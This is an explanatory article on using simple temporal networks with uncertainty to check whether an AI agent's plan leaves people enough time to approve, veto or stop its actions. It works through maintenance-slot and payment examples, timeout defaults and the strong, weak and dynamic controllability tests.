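# Checking that an AI agent's plan leaves people time to intervene

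## Plans with uncertain durations and the time people need to intervene

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending payments, without a person directing each one. Its plan may include points at which a person can approve, cancel or stop an action. Whether people can use those points depends on timing, which depends partly on steps whose duration isn't known in advance. Since the 1990s, researchers in automated planning, the field of computer science concerned with choosing and scheduling actions, have studied how to check beforehand whether a plan with uncertain durations can meet all its time limits. Their main tool is the simple temporal network with uncertainty, a set of events and time limits in which the agent chooses some durations and the others depend on outside events.

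Suppose an agent has to change the structure of a company's customer database. It first rehearses the change on a copy, which takes between 10 and 40 minutes, and then sends the results to an engineer, who needs 30 minutes to review them. The real change must begin within 60 minutes of the rehearsal's start, because the maintenance period ends soon afterwards. The plan includes the same review step however long the rehearsal takes, but the engineer has up to 50 minutes for it after a 10-minute rehearsal and at most 20 after a 40-minute one.

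*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for real control: good enough evidence to judge by, time to study it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". Time is the only one of the four that a designer can calculate from the plan before the agent starts.

Chemical engineers make a similar calculation for alarms. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start from the "process safety time", which runs from the alarm to the hazardous event if nobody acts. Engineers first estimate this time by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the dangerous value by the speed at which the temperature, pressure or level is changing, then correct the estimate by simulating the plant. Within that time an operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do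 and do it. An industry guideline recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for this. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a unit that recovers xylene, including one in which a compressor heated from its alarm setting of 80°C to its limit of 120°C. All three faults left far less time than the guideline's minimum, and the engineers concluded that the alarms could not count as an effective layer of protection. The British safety regulator, HSE, gives the general rule in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that alarm levels should leave operators enough time to respond before the plant's condition escalates.

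### Approving, vetoing and stopping

The *oversight window* is the interval in which a person has the information they need and can still stop or change an action. It has to be long enough for a notice to reach the person, for the person to read the material and decide, and for the decision to take effect. If it is too short, the amount of harm depends on what happens when the person doesn't respond.

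At an *approval gate*, the agent must wait for a person's approval before it continues. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, calls this the standard safety pattern for agents that take irreversible actions, and objects to the usual assumption that the reviewer is always available. The action stays blocked until the reviewer answers, but a slow review uses up time that the rest of the plan needs. The maintenance period keeps running down while the engineer reads, and she may have to choose between missing it and approving a change she has only skimmed. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that the quality of review can drop when requests come too often or under time pressure. Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a repeated notification, a safe default or an orderly abort. If the default were to proceed,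 the agent could act without anyone's approval, and the step would no longer be an approval gate.

Where an approval gate falls in the plan matters as much as how long it lasts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, it is notifying people of an action they can no longer control.

A *veto window* is a guaranteed delay before an action, during which a person may cancel it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes this arrangement as level 6 of a ten-level scale, where the person has a limited time to veto what the computer is about to do. The scale dates back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, according to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). Because the action goes ahead unless the person cancels it,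 their entire response has to fit inside the delay. If the delay is ten minutes, the notification takes four minutes to arrive and a cancellation takes one minute to reach the program that will act, the person has five minutes to read and decide. Checking only that the plan contains a ten-minute delay would overestimate that time by a factor of two.

A *stop command* interrupts an action already under way, at a moment no one has scheduled. It is useful from when a sign of trouble becomes visible until a stop can no longer prevent the harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and note that the delay between a warning sign and the possible failure limits what an overseer can do in time.

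Stopping also takes time. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has handled the interruption of dangerous machines, Perez (2026) observes that physics determines how long a train needs to stop, and that no rule can shorten that time. Regulators can only set speed limits and distances between trains so that the stop a train can achieve is good enough. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state".

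Some actions leave people no time to intervene. Shneiderman gives airbags and anti-lock brakes as cases where only careful design and testing beforehand can help. Emergency switches and rollbacks may not always work for agents, since some of their actions are irreversible (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). An emergency stop is also often more than the situation requires. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses the word "intervention" only for a temporary change after which the automated process can resume, which an emergency stop does not allow.

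*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of action grow longer. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of what comes next. Because people then have fewer chances to intervene, each one matters more, and a designer has more reason to verify that people will have time to use it.

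### Events, time limits and negative cycles

A *timepoint* is an event in a plan, such as the start or end of a step, whose time is a variable. A *difference constraint* limits how far one timepoint may lie after another. It has the form Y − X ≤ d, where X and Y are timepoints and d is a number. A *simple temporal network*, or STN, is a set of timepoints together with a set of difference constraints.

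Most everyday limits fit this form. "The change starts at most 60 minutes after the rehearsal starts" is already a difference constraint. A minimum gap, such as "M comes at least 30 minutes after R", means M − R ≥ 30, which can be rewritten as R − M ≤ −30. For limits in clock time, the modeller adds a reference timepoint fixed at zero, such as midnight, and measures every other event from it. An STN is *consistent* if it has a schedule, which is an assignment of times to the timepoints that satisfies all the constraints.

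To test consistency, one draws the network as a *distance graph*. Every timepoint becomes a node, and every constraint Y − X ≤ d becomes an arrow, or edge, from X to Y with weight d. In the database example, let S be the start of the rehearsal, R the moment when the results are ready and M the start of the real change. Suppose for now that the rehearsal takes at least 40 minutes. The graph has three edges:

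- from S to M with weight 60, because M − S ≤ 60 (the deadline);
- from M to R with weight −30, because R − M ≤ −30 (30 minutes for the engineer);
- from R to S with weight −40, because S − R ≤ −40 (the rehearsal).

The edges form a loop from S through M and R back to S. Adding the three constraints gives

(M − S) + (R − M) + (S − R) ≤ 60 − 30 − 40.

Every timepoint on the left appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the left side is 0 whatever the schedule. The right side is −10. Since 0 is not less than or equal to −10, no schedule exists. The timepoints cancel in the same way around any loop, so a *negative cycle*, a loop whose weights add up to less than zero, always rules out a schedule. The sum also shows how much time the plan is short by, which here is 10 minutes.

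The converse also holds. Hunsberger's tutorial *The Dynamic Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (2013) credits Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991) with the full theorem, that an STN is consistent exactly when its graph has no negative cycle. The proof builds a schedule by adding an extra node with a zero-weight edge to every timepoint, then setting each timepoint's time to the length of the shortest path from the extra node. These shortest lengths exist because there are no negative cycles. For any edge from X to Y with weight d, the shortest path to Y cannot be longer than the shortest path to X followed by that edge. So Y ≤ X + d, which is the constraint itself. Standard shortest-path algorithms compute these times quickly. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, for example, takes a number of steps proportional to m times n for a network with n timepoints and m constraints.

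### Durations that the agent does not choose

Entering the rehearsal's true range, 10 to 40 minutes, into the STN as a pair of ordinary constraints makes the network consistent, because an STN lets the planner choose every duration. One valid schedule starts the rehearsal at minute 0, ends it at minute 30 and begins the real change at minute 60. But the agent can't promise the engineer this schedule, because it depends on the rehearsal taking at most 30 minutes, which the agent can't ensure.

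Hunsberger and Posenato (2025), in *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty*, make the same point with a repair technician whose drive to a client takes 20 to 40 minutes and whose repair takes 30 to 90. Modeled as an STN, the problem is easy to solve because the technician can just choose a 30-minute drive and a one-hour repair.

The remedy is the *contingent link*, which Hunsberger and Posenato write as (A, x, y, C). A step starts at A and ends at C, and its duration C − A is between x and y, where 0 < x < y. The *executor*, the program that runs the plan, typically decides when A happens. It does not decide when C happens, and learns the duration only when it observes C. An STN with one or more contingent links is a *simple temporal network with uncertainty*, or STNU. In the database plan, the rehearsal becomes the link (S, 10, 40, R). The agent controls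 S and M, but R depends on how long the rehearsal takes.

Bhargava and Williams (2019), in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*, follow the convention that "nature" chooses the contingent timepoints. They distinguish contingent links, which nature is certain to respect, from *requirement constraints*, which the agent has to satisfy. The deadline and the engineer's 30 minutes are requirement constraints. The model assumes that nature respects the contingent links, so the mathematics does not cover a rehearsal that runs for 50 minutes.

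With durations out of the agent's hands, the existence of one good schedule is no longer enough. The plan has to work for every combination of durations within the bounds, and whether it can do so depends on when the agent learns them:

- *Strong controllability*: the agent can make no use of the durations as they emerge, so one timetable fixed in advance has to keep every limit whatever they turn out to be.
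- *Weak controllability*: the agent learns all the durations before the start, and for every combination of them some timetable works.
- *Dynamic controllability*: the agent learns each duration only when the step ends, and a strategy that reacts only to events already seen keeps every limit whatever the durations turn out to be.

Every strongly controllable network is also dynamically controllable, and every dynamically controllable network is also weakly controllable. The technician's problem is dynamically but not strongly controllable. The repair must begin within 10 minutes of arrival, but the arrival time can vary by 20 minutes, so no start time fixed in advance is safe. The technician can instead choose the start time after arriving. In Hunsberger and Posenato's strategy, the technician leaves at 9:30, waits 10 minutes at the client's house if the drive took less than 35 minutes, and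 waits 5 minutes otherwise. This strategy also meets the requirements that the repair start no earlier than 10:00 and end within 135 minutes of departure.

The database plan fails all three tests. If the rehearsal takes 40 minutes, the engineer's half hour ends at minute 70, ten minutes after the deadline. Knowing the rehearsal's length in advance would not prevent this.

The tests differ in how much computation they need, which computer scientists describe with complexity classes. A problem is solvable in *polynomial time* if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For a *coNP-complete* problem, a short counterexample can prove that the answer is no, but every known method of solving the problem can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial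 amount of memory and unlimited time, and they are at least as hard as coNP-complete problems.

Bhargava and Williams report that strong and dynamic controllability of an STNU can both be checked in polynomial time, while weak controllability, which makes the most generous assumption about what the agent knows, is coNP-complete. The polynomial-time dynamic test suits agents under human review, because such an agent usually learns that a test has finished or a person has replied at the moment it happens. Checking becomes harder when some constraints apply only after a particular observation, for example only if the reviewer says no. The dynamic test for such conditional networks is PSPACE-complete even with no uncertain durations.

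### Origins of the theory, and another field with the same name

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl introduced the simple temporal network (STN) in 1991 as part of a wider study of temporal constraints. Vidal and Ghallab added uncertain durations to these networks in 1996 for use in planning. In *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, Vidal and Fargier (1997) argued that consistency was the wrong property to check when the outside world determines some of the durations, and proposed strong, weak and dynamic controllability instead. They called that paper a preliminary report, and a fuller journal article followed in 1999. Later researchers applied the networks to spacecraft, robots, business workflows and patient scheduling. Researchers have recently begun to apply them to the approval steps of AI agents, mostly by combining these earlier methods.

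A search for "controllability of temporal networks" also finds papers in control theory and network science that use the phrase differently, and theorems do not carry over between that work and planning. In those fields, a temporal network is a graph whose connections appear and disappear over time, such as contacts between people or signals between brain regions. It is controllable if inputs at a few nodes can steer the whole system to any desired state. In planning, the nodes are events, the edges are time limits, and the network is controllable if the agent can keep those limits despite the durations it does not choose.

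## Writing a review or veto window as timing constraints

An agent has to install a change on a running system during a maintenance slot, and a person has to approve the change first. The agent starts at minute 0, and the slot closes at minute 75. Preparing the change takes 20 to 40 minutes. The agent then has 15 minutes to ask for approval, because the reviewer relies on test results that become misleading as the system changes. She answers 5 to 30 minutes after the request. If she agrees, the agent has 10 minutes to commit (install) the change before the approval expires. The numbers are made up, but each kind of limit occurs in practice.

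The plan has five timepoints: the start S, the end of the preparation P, the request Q, the reply R and the commit K.

| Rule | In the network | Who determines the duration |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation takes 20 to 40 minutes | contingent link (S, 20, 40, P) | the outside world |
| The request follows within 15 minutes | 0 ≤ Q − P ≤ 15 | the agent |
| The reviewer answers in 5 to 30 minutes | contingent link (Q, 5, 30, R) | the reviewer |
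| The commit follows within 10 minutes of the reply | 0 ≤ K − R ≤ 10 | the agent |
| The slot closes at minute 75 | K − S ≤ 75 | the agent, as far as the links allow |

The limit K − R ≥ 0 makes the step an approval gate, because the agent can't commit before the reviewer replies. With K − R ≤ 10 alone, the agent could commit before the reply and still satisfy every constraint.

The simplest strategy is to ask as soon as the preparation ends and commit as soon as the reviewer agrees. In the slowest case, the preparation takes 40 minutes and the reply takes 30, so the agent commits at minute 70, five minutes before the deadline. The agent can also delay the request, for example to combine several approvals in one message, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. It must send the request by minute 45, because a 30-minute reply would then arrive at minute 75. The agent can therefore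 wait the full 15 minutes after a 20-minute preparation, but only 5 minutes after a 40-minute one.

If the slot closed at minute 65, no strategy would be safe. When both uncertain durations are at their longest, the loop from S through K, R, Q and P back to S has the weights 65, 0, −30, 0 and −40, which add up to −5. No schedule would work then, even for an agent that knew both durations beforehand. The plan would fail the check, although it might succeed on most nights.

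### Modelling the answer, or guaranteeing the time

The maintenance plan treats the reviewer's answer as a contingent link, like the preparation. Combi, Viganò and Zavatteri (2015), in *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)*, also model every task in a business workflow as a contingent link. Their example is writing their own paper, which needs some minimum time and has to end by the submission deadline, but nobody can predict exactly when it will end. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) does the same for factory workers beside robots, treating the operator's activities as uncertain in time and outside the system's control.

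With this encoding, a passed check means that the agent can cope with any answer that arrives within 30 minutes. The range of 5 to 30 minutes describes how long the reviewer takes to answer. It doesn't ensure that 30 minutes is enough time to understand the change, and the plan would still pass if she always clicked "approve" after five.

Reviewers are also available only during working hours. Combi and colleagues add the hours in which people in a given role may act, for example 9:00 to 13:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. If the reply has to arrive before a 13:00 break and can take 30 minutes, the request must go out by 12:30. They join the workflow and the working hours in a single network because the two can each pass a check alone and still be incompatible.

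A veto window needs a different constraint. Let N be the moment when the agent sends a notice. The agent guarantees a minimum gap, K − N ≥ g. This is an ordinary requirement constraint, which the agent can satisfy whether or not anyone answers. Suppose the agent in the maintenance plan sends a notice when the preparation ends and commits unless somebody cancels. The longest window it can always guarantee is 35 minutes, because a 40-minute preparation leaves that much of the slot. Passing this check means that people will have time to cancel, but not that anyone will use it.

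The gap has to cover delivery and cancellation as well as reading. The earlier ten-minute delay allowed up to four minutes for delivery, five for the person and one for the cancellation. If the agent gets a delivery receipt, the modeller can add the delivery D as a contingent timepoint and require K − D ≥ 6. The agent can then act after seven minutes if the notice arrives after one. Without a receipt, it has to assume the slowest delivery and wait all ten.

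GitHub, a platform on which programmers store and release code, offers both arrangements. Its *Deployments and environments* describes "required reviewers", a list of up to six people or teams, one of whom has to approve a job before it continues. It also describes a "wait timer", which delays a job by between 1 minute and 30 days (43,200 minutes). The timer starts when something triggers the job, so people can use the delay to object only if they hear about the job promptly. By default, administrators can bypass these rules, so a network that contains the constraint K − R ≥ 0 would be wrong about any release that an administrator forces through.

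The two encodings also delay the agent by different amounts. With an approval gate, an agent that prepares for 20 minutes and gets approval five minutes later can commit at minute 25. A 35-minute veto window would hold the same change until minute 55, even if the reviewer had decided after five minutes not to object. FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design standards from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ranks approval and veto as neighbouring levels of automation, with veto the more automated. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends neither and advises designers to go no further than a system that suggests a preferred option.

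Switching from approval to veto doesn't create time for a review. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs, and rules out approval of each action where the available time is shorter. The designer can then either leave the action to people or let the agent act within limits an accountable person has set in advance, while a supervisor watches and can veto or halt its actions. But a supervisor who wanted to judge a single action before it happened would also have too little time, so most of the protection has to come from the limits, which Ghanem builds around reversible actions, and from audits afterwards.

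Modeling a person's response as a contingent link also oversimplifies how people behave. Morgan, Schalkwyk and colleagues, in *Simple Temporal Networks for Improvisational Teamwork*, consider a robot and a person who pack a box together without talking. The person has to seal the box 2 to 8 seconds after the robot puts the item in, and also 4 to 6 seconds after finishing their own previous step. An STNU can't represent this because it allows only one contingent link for each uncontrolled event, and because the person, unlike a random process, adjusts to meet both limits. Similarly, a reviewer who can see that the slot closes at minute 65 may answer in 25 minutes instead of 30, and the plan that failed the check would succeed. For oversight, the stricter STNU model still seems better, because a plan that works only if the reviewer reads faster near the deadline puts her under pressure that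 makes reviews worse.

### When nobody answers

The contingent link (Q, 5, 30, R) assumes that a reply always comes within 30 minutes, but reviewers sometimes miss messages. A timeout guarantees the upper bound by having the executor stop waiting 30 minutes after the request. R then means "the reply or the timeout, whichever is first". The designer still has to decide whether silence counts as a refusal or as permission to proceed. Both choices produce the same timepoints and bounds, so the check returns the same result for both.

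The 65-minute deadline in the earlier version is five minutes too short. Cutting the timeout from 30 minutes to 25 fixes this, since 40 + 25 = 65. But the plan then passes the check even if the reviewer needs 28 minutes. If silence means "refuse", she finds the request closed and the change waits for another slot. If silence means "proceed", the agent installs the change while she is still reading.

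Under "refuse", the rule that nothing happens without approval holds however badly the timing goes. The check then protects the work: it establishes whether an approved change can still go in before the slot closes. Under "proceed", the person's control depends entirely on the timing, because the gate has become a veto window that an early yes can cut short. The modeller should therefore add a requirement constraint that keeps the timeout from arriving before a reviewer has had the time she needs. (An explicit "no" cancels the commit and may call for other steps, which takes a network with branches.)

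Recent designs for controlling agents mostly refuse an action if no decision arrives in time. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that intercept agents' actions, recommends denial when an approval request times out. For actions that the system has deferred for lack of a clear decision, it requires denial by default and forbids letting them through on timeout. In *Right to History* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, a timeout counts as a rejection. GitHub lets outside services decide whether a release may continue, and fails the job if they don't respond within 30 days.

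Treating a timeout as a refusal is safe only where doing nothing is safe. In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe studied a simulated disaster response where refusing by default would have let fires spread to neighbouring buildings. A human commander and six fire-engine agents had to divide their resources before that happened. The researchers calculated how long to let the person think before the decision passed back to the agents. In one test, the best policy left the decision with the person as long as more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline. After that the agents took over, since they decided faster, though worse on average.

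### Durations that are too short

In the maintenance plan, slow steps are the problem because they use up the time before a deadline. A fast step can be just as harmful when people can review or veto it only while it is running.

Suppose an agent submits a payment, which settles 15 to 60 minutes later and can't be recalled after that. A person needs 20 minutes to notice a mistake and recall the payment. Let N, B and C be the times of the notice to that person, the submission and the settlement. The settlement is a contingent link (B, 15, 60, C), and the person's 20 minutes become the requirement constraint C − N ≥ 20. The worst case is the shortest duration, 15 minutes. Then C = B + 15, and the constraint becomes B − N ≥ 5, so the agent has to send the notice at least five minutes before it submits the payment.

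Many systems can't do this, because they produce the notice from the record of the submitted payment. That adds the constraint N − B ≥ 0, and with a 15-minute settlement the person has at most 15 minutes. The loop from B through C and N back to B has the weights 15, −20 and 0, which again add up to −5. No strategy works, because the agent can't slow the settlement down. A designer who tested the system with typical payments could easily miss the problem. If settlement took 40 minutes on average, a notice sent at submission would seem to leave twice the time the person needs.

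The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers* sets a similar window. A person who sends money abroad can generally cancel within 30 minutes of paying, for example by handing over cash or authorizing the payment, but only if the recipient hasn't yet picked up the money or received it in an account. If the money arrives after four minutes, the sender has had only four minutes to cancel, so a faster transfer service can leave its customers less time to change their minds. A provider could guarantee the full 30 minutes by holding the money that long before releasing it. This would replace a delay that nobody controls with a minimum delay that the provider controls.

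### When waiting is free, and when it isn't

The check is trivial for some plans. Without its limits of 15, 10 and 75 minutes, for example, the maintenance plan is only an order of events with two uncertain durations. The agent can wait for each event before taking the next step, so the plan passes whether the reviewer needs 30 minutes or three weeks. A veto window of any length also passes, as long as it ends with an action the agent can postpone.

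Some agent software comes close to this. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that suspends an action needing approval, saves its complete details and lets the agent carry on with other tasks. Once a person approves, the system resumes the action from the saved point with the same parameters. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* also asks that actions which don't depend on a deferred one go ahead, but it requires a cap on how many actions may be waiting, beyond which the system denies new ones.

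The check becomes informative when waiting can break a limit. The limit may be a deadline, or it may come from a process that nobody can pause, such as a settling payment or a spreading fire. Expiring approvals and evidence also impose limits, but they are easier to overlook.

If approvals expire, a reviewer can answer too early. Suppose the company also forbids changes before minute 55. If the preparation takes 20 minutes, the agent has to send the request by minute 35. The reviewer may answer at minute 40, and her approval then expires at minute 50, five minutes before the agent may use it. If the company instead allows changes from minute 50, the agent has a safe strategy. It sends the request at minute 35 or when the preparation ends, whichever is later, and commits at minute 50 or when the reply arrives, whichever is later.

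Evidence keeps ageing while the reviewer reads it. In the maintenance plan, the test results can be 15 minutes old at the request, 45 at the reply and 55 at the commit, even if the agent keeps both of its limits. If the results are reliable for only 45 minutes, the modeller should limit their age at the commit with K − P ≤ 45, which leaves the agent 15 minutes for its own delays. If they are reliable for less than 30 minutes, no strategy works even without a deadline, because the reviewer alone can take 30 minutes.

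In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measure an approval's age from the observation behind it rather than from the verdict. They replayed recorded runs of five simulated systems and tested whether actions that were acceptable when checked were still acceptable eight control steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the correct approvals had expired by then, depending on the system. They focus on language models that approve the actions of automated control systems, but note that any delayed approver faces the same hazard.

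A time limit suits some systems much better than others. Shraga and colleagues also counted how often the verdict on an action changed in either direction. In a simulated online marketplace that repairs its own faults, 16.5% of verdicts had changed after one step and 32.7% after eight, so newer approvals were more reliable. In two other systems, about 48% had changed after one step and the share hardly grew after that, so a shorter limit would have helped little. Fixed limits can also reduce performance. In a simulated sensor network, rejecting every approval beyond a set age lowered the average score from −960 to −1200.

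Shraga and colleagues instead estimated a lifetime for each approval. They divided the distance between a measured value and its safety threshold by the value's recent rate of change, much as chemical engineers first estimate how long an operator has after an alarm. In the sensor network, this cut the share of expired approvals from 24% to zero without lowering the score. The estimate can still be too long if the value changes suddenly. It is also of limited use in an STNU, where each limit must be fixed before the plan starts. The modeller has to pick a limit short enough for the fastest change the plan should withstand, and accept that the agent will discard approvals that are still valid when the value changes more slowly.

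The alternative is to check again just before acting. The control layer in *Right to History* sends an approved action back through its checks, because permissions may have changed during the wait. In *Faramesh* (2026), a similar design, a person's approval only updates the information the system then uses to decide again. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) ties an approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact item the reviewer saw, so any later edit invalidates the approval. If the check fails, the system blocks the action and can ask a person for a new decision.

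That new decision takes time too. In the maintenance plan, a 40-minute preparation and two 30-minute reviews would last until minute 100. The agent can be sure of fitting in a second review only if it sends the new request by minute 45, so it must discover the problem by then. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) calls the time a system takes to recognize that an earlier understanding no longer applies "invalidation latency". Dykstra suggests measuring it by deliberately changing something, such as a software dependency or a tool's permissions, and watching how the system responds. If the agent repeats its checks only when it commits, it may not discover the problem until minute 70, when even the fastest possible answer would arrive just as the slot closes.

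## Strong and weak controllability: fixed timetables and durations known beforehand

The safe strategy for the maintenance plan reacts to events, so nobody can predict the minute when the agent will send its request or commit the change. The strong test requires a fixed timetable, while the weak test assumes that the agent knows every duration before it starts.

The formal definitions of both tests rely on two terms. A *situation* is one complete set of durations for the contingent links, such as a 25-minute preparation and a 10-minute reply. Fixing those durations turns the STNU into an ordinary STN, which planners call the *projection* for that situation. In the definitions that Rossi, Venable and Yorke-Smith (2011), in *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems*, take over from Vidal and Fargier, the two tests differ only in the order of the conditions:

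- *Strong controllability*: there is one set of times for the agent's own timepoints that satisfies the constraints in every projection.
- *Weak controllability*: for every projection there is a set of times that satisfies its constraints, and the times may differ from one projection to the next.

### Reducing the strong test to a search for negative cycles

A fixed timetable has to survive the worst case of each constraint. Since a constraint involves at most two timepoints, its worst case is easy to find. Take a requirement constraint Y − X ≤ d. It is hardest to satisfy when Y is late and X is early, which gives a reduction in three steps:

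1. If Y ends a contingent link (A, x, y, Y), replace Y with A + y, its latest possible time.
2. If X ends a contingent link (B, v, w, X), replace X with B + v, its earliest possible time.
3. Move the numbers to the right-hand side. What remains is an ordinary STN over the timepoints that the agent controls, and the plan is strongly controllable exactly when this STN has no negative cycle.

Any schedule for the reduced network is also a safe timetable for the original plan. In the maintenance plan, the agent controls the start S, the request Q and the commit K. The end of the preparation P and the reply R disappear:

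| Limit in the plan | Worst case | Limit on the agent's own times |
|---|---|---|
| Q − P ≥ 0 | preparation takes 40 minutes | Q − S ≥ 40 |
| Q − P ≤ 15 | preparation takes 20 minutes | Q − S ≤ 35 |
| K − R ≥ 0 | reply takes 30 minutes | K − Q ≥ 30 |
| K − R ≤ 10 | reply takes 5 minutes | K − Q ≤ 15 |
| K − S ≤ 75 | none | K − S ≤ 75 |

The request would have to come at minute 40 or later but also by minute 35. In the distance graph, the edge from S to Q has weight 35 and the edge back has weight −40, so the loop sums to −5 and the plan fails. The commit has the same problem, since it would have to come at least 30 minutes but no more than 15 minutes after the request.

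Lengthening the maintenance slot would not help, because neither loop includes the deadline. No fixed timetable works because the agent has to act within 15 minutes after an event whose time varies by 20 minutes, and then within 10 minutes after one whose time varies by 25. A fixed time can satisfy "no earlier than the event and at most w minutes after it" only if w is at least as large as the variation. Rossi and colleagues repeat an example from Vidal and Fargier that fails for the same reason, in which cooking takes 20 to 40 minutes and dinner has to start within 10 minutes of the food being ready.

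Suppose the company drops the 15-minute limit on the age of the test results and the 10-minute limit on the approval. Three constraints remain, and their only loop has the weights 75, −30 and −40, which add up to 5, so the plan passes with the request at minute 40 and the commit at minute 70. The same timetable would work if the company instead raised the two limits to 20 and 25 minutes respectively.

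The result also depends on what triggers the request. If the test software sends it automatically when the preparation ends, the reviewer's contingent link starts at P, a time the agent doesn't choose. The reply arrives between minute 25 and minute 70, and the limit on the age of the results at the request no longer matters. Only the approval's expiry still rules out a fixed commit time. Bit-Monnot and Morris (2020), in *Dynamic Controllability of Partially Observable Temporal Plans*, allow such chains of contingent links. Bhargava and Williams require every contingent link to start at a timepoint that the agent controls, and suggest separating chained links with a zero-length requirement constraint. Adding that constraint changes the result of the strong test, because a request at a fixed minute can't always coincide with the end of a preparation whose length varies.

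The reduction goes through the constraints once, and the search for a negative cycle takes most of the time. For n timepoints and m constraints, Bhargava and Williams give the total time as O(mn), or proportional to m times n, the same as for an ordinary STN. Rossi and colleagues give O(n³) for a version that also returns the reduced network in its minimal form, with the tightest range for each pair of timepoints. For a plan with 100 timepoints and 300 constraints, mn is 30,000 and n³ is a million, so both are easy for a computer. Limits that allow alternatives, such as "before lunch or after it", make the problem much harder.

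### Where a fixed timetable suits human review

Rossi and colleagues, following Vidal and Fargier, say strong controllability is useful when the agent can't observe the durations at all, and when other activities depend on its timetable, as in production planning. *A More Efficient and Informed Algorithm to Check Weak Controllability* (Sumic and Vidal, 2024) adds the case of a strict promise to a client about when things will happen. Those papers don't apply this to human review, but a reviewer with a full calendar is in much the same position as the client.

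In the version without the two limits, the company can book the reviewer days ahead for minutes 40 to 70. The preparation will have ended by minute 40 whatever happens, so she has the full half hour. If the agent instead sent its request as soon as it was ready, the request could arrive any time between minutes 20 and 40, and she would have to keep 50 minutes free to guarantee a 30-minute review.

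Veto windows suit a fixed timetable even better, because the action goes ahead unless somebody cancels, so the agent needs no information from the person to decide when to act. In the veto version of the maintenance plan, the agent sends its notice when the preparation ends and must then wait at least 35 minutes. It can announce at the start that it will make the change at minute 75. People then have 35 minutes to object after the slowest preparation and 55 after the fastest, and they know the deadline before the notice arrives. The change may happen up to 20 minutes later than it would if the agent counted 35 minutes from each notice.

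The ten-minute wait for an agent without delivery receipts came from the same reduction, which replaces the delivery time with its latest value.

An approval gate is different because the commit depends on the reviewer's answer. The network includes when the reply arrives but not what it says, so passing the strong test shows only that a reply will have arrived by minute 70. An executor that only followed the timetable would install the change at minute 70 even if the reviewer had refused it. The designer can add a rule that the agent commits at minute 70 only after a yes, and the timing result still holds, but the agent doesn't act any sooner when the answer comes quickly. If the preparation takes 20 minutes and the reply five, the agent still sends the request at minute 40, receives the approval at minute 45 and uses it at minute 70, when the approval is 25 minutes old and the test results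 are 50 minutes old. The plan passed only because the company had removed the rules against using approvals and test results this old.

### Weak controllability and the number of combinations

*Study of the Computational Complexity of the Repair Problem* (Maris, Sumic and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's advance knowledge in the weak test to having an oracle. A preparation can take any time from 20 to 40 minutes, so there are infinitely many possible situations, but it is enough to check the extreme ones, where each duration is either its shortest or its longest.

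This follows from how negative cycles work. In the distance graph of a projection, a contingent link with duration t gives an edge of weight t from its start to its end and an edge of weight −t back. A loop that visits no timepoint twice can use at most one of these edges, except for the loop that goes out and back along the link, which has weight zero. Lengthening a duration in the loop therefore always raises the loop's weight or always lowers it, so the weight is lowest when every duration in the loop is at one of its two bounds. If any situation makes the loop negative, some combination of extreme durations does too.

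The original algorithm therefore sets each contingent link to its shortest or longest duration and tests every combination for consistency. The maintenance plan has two contingent links, giving four combinations. If the agent asks and commits as soon as it can, it commits at minute 25, 45, 50 or 70, depending on the combination. These are all before minute 75, so the plan is weakly controllable. Each further contingent link doubles the number of combinations, so ten links give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion.

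Checking each duration separately isn't enough to establish weak controllability. Planners call an STNU *pseudo-controllable* if the other constraints, treated as an ordinary STN, don't rule out any part of a contingent link's range. Rossi and colleagues explain that every weakly controllable network is pseudo-controllable, but that the reverse isn't always true. The version of the maintenance plan in which the slot closes at minute 65 is pseudo-controllable but not weakly controllable. A 40-minute preparation is possible if the reply takes at most 25 minutes, and a 30-minute reply is possible if the preparation takes at most 35. Every duration therefore appears in some workable schedule, but the plan fails when both steps take their maximum time.

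Vidal and Fargier conjectured that testing weak controllability was hard, and Rossi and colleagues credit the proof to Morris and Muscettola in 1999. The problem is coNP-complete, and the short counterexample is a single combination of durations that produces a negative cycle. According to Maris and colleagues, the hardness proof takes a well-known hard problem, deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, and translates it into a temporal network.

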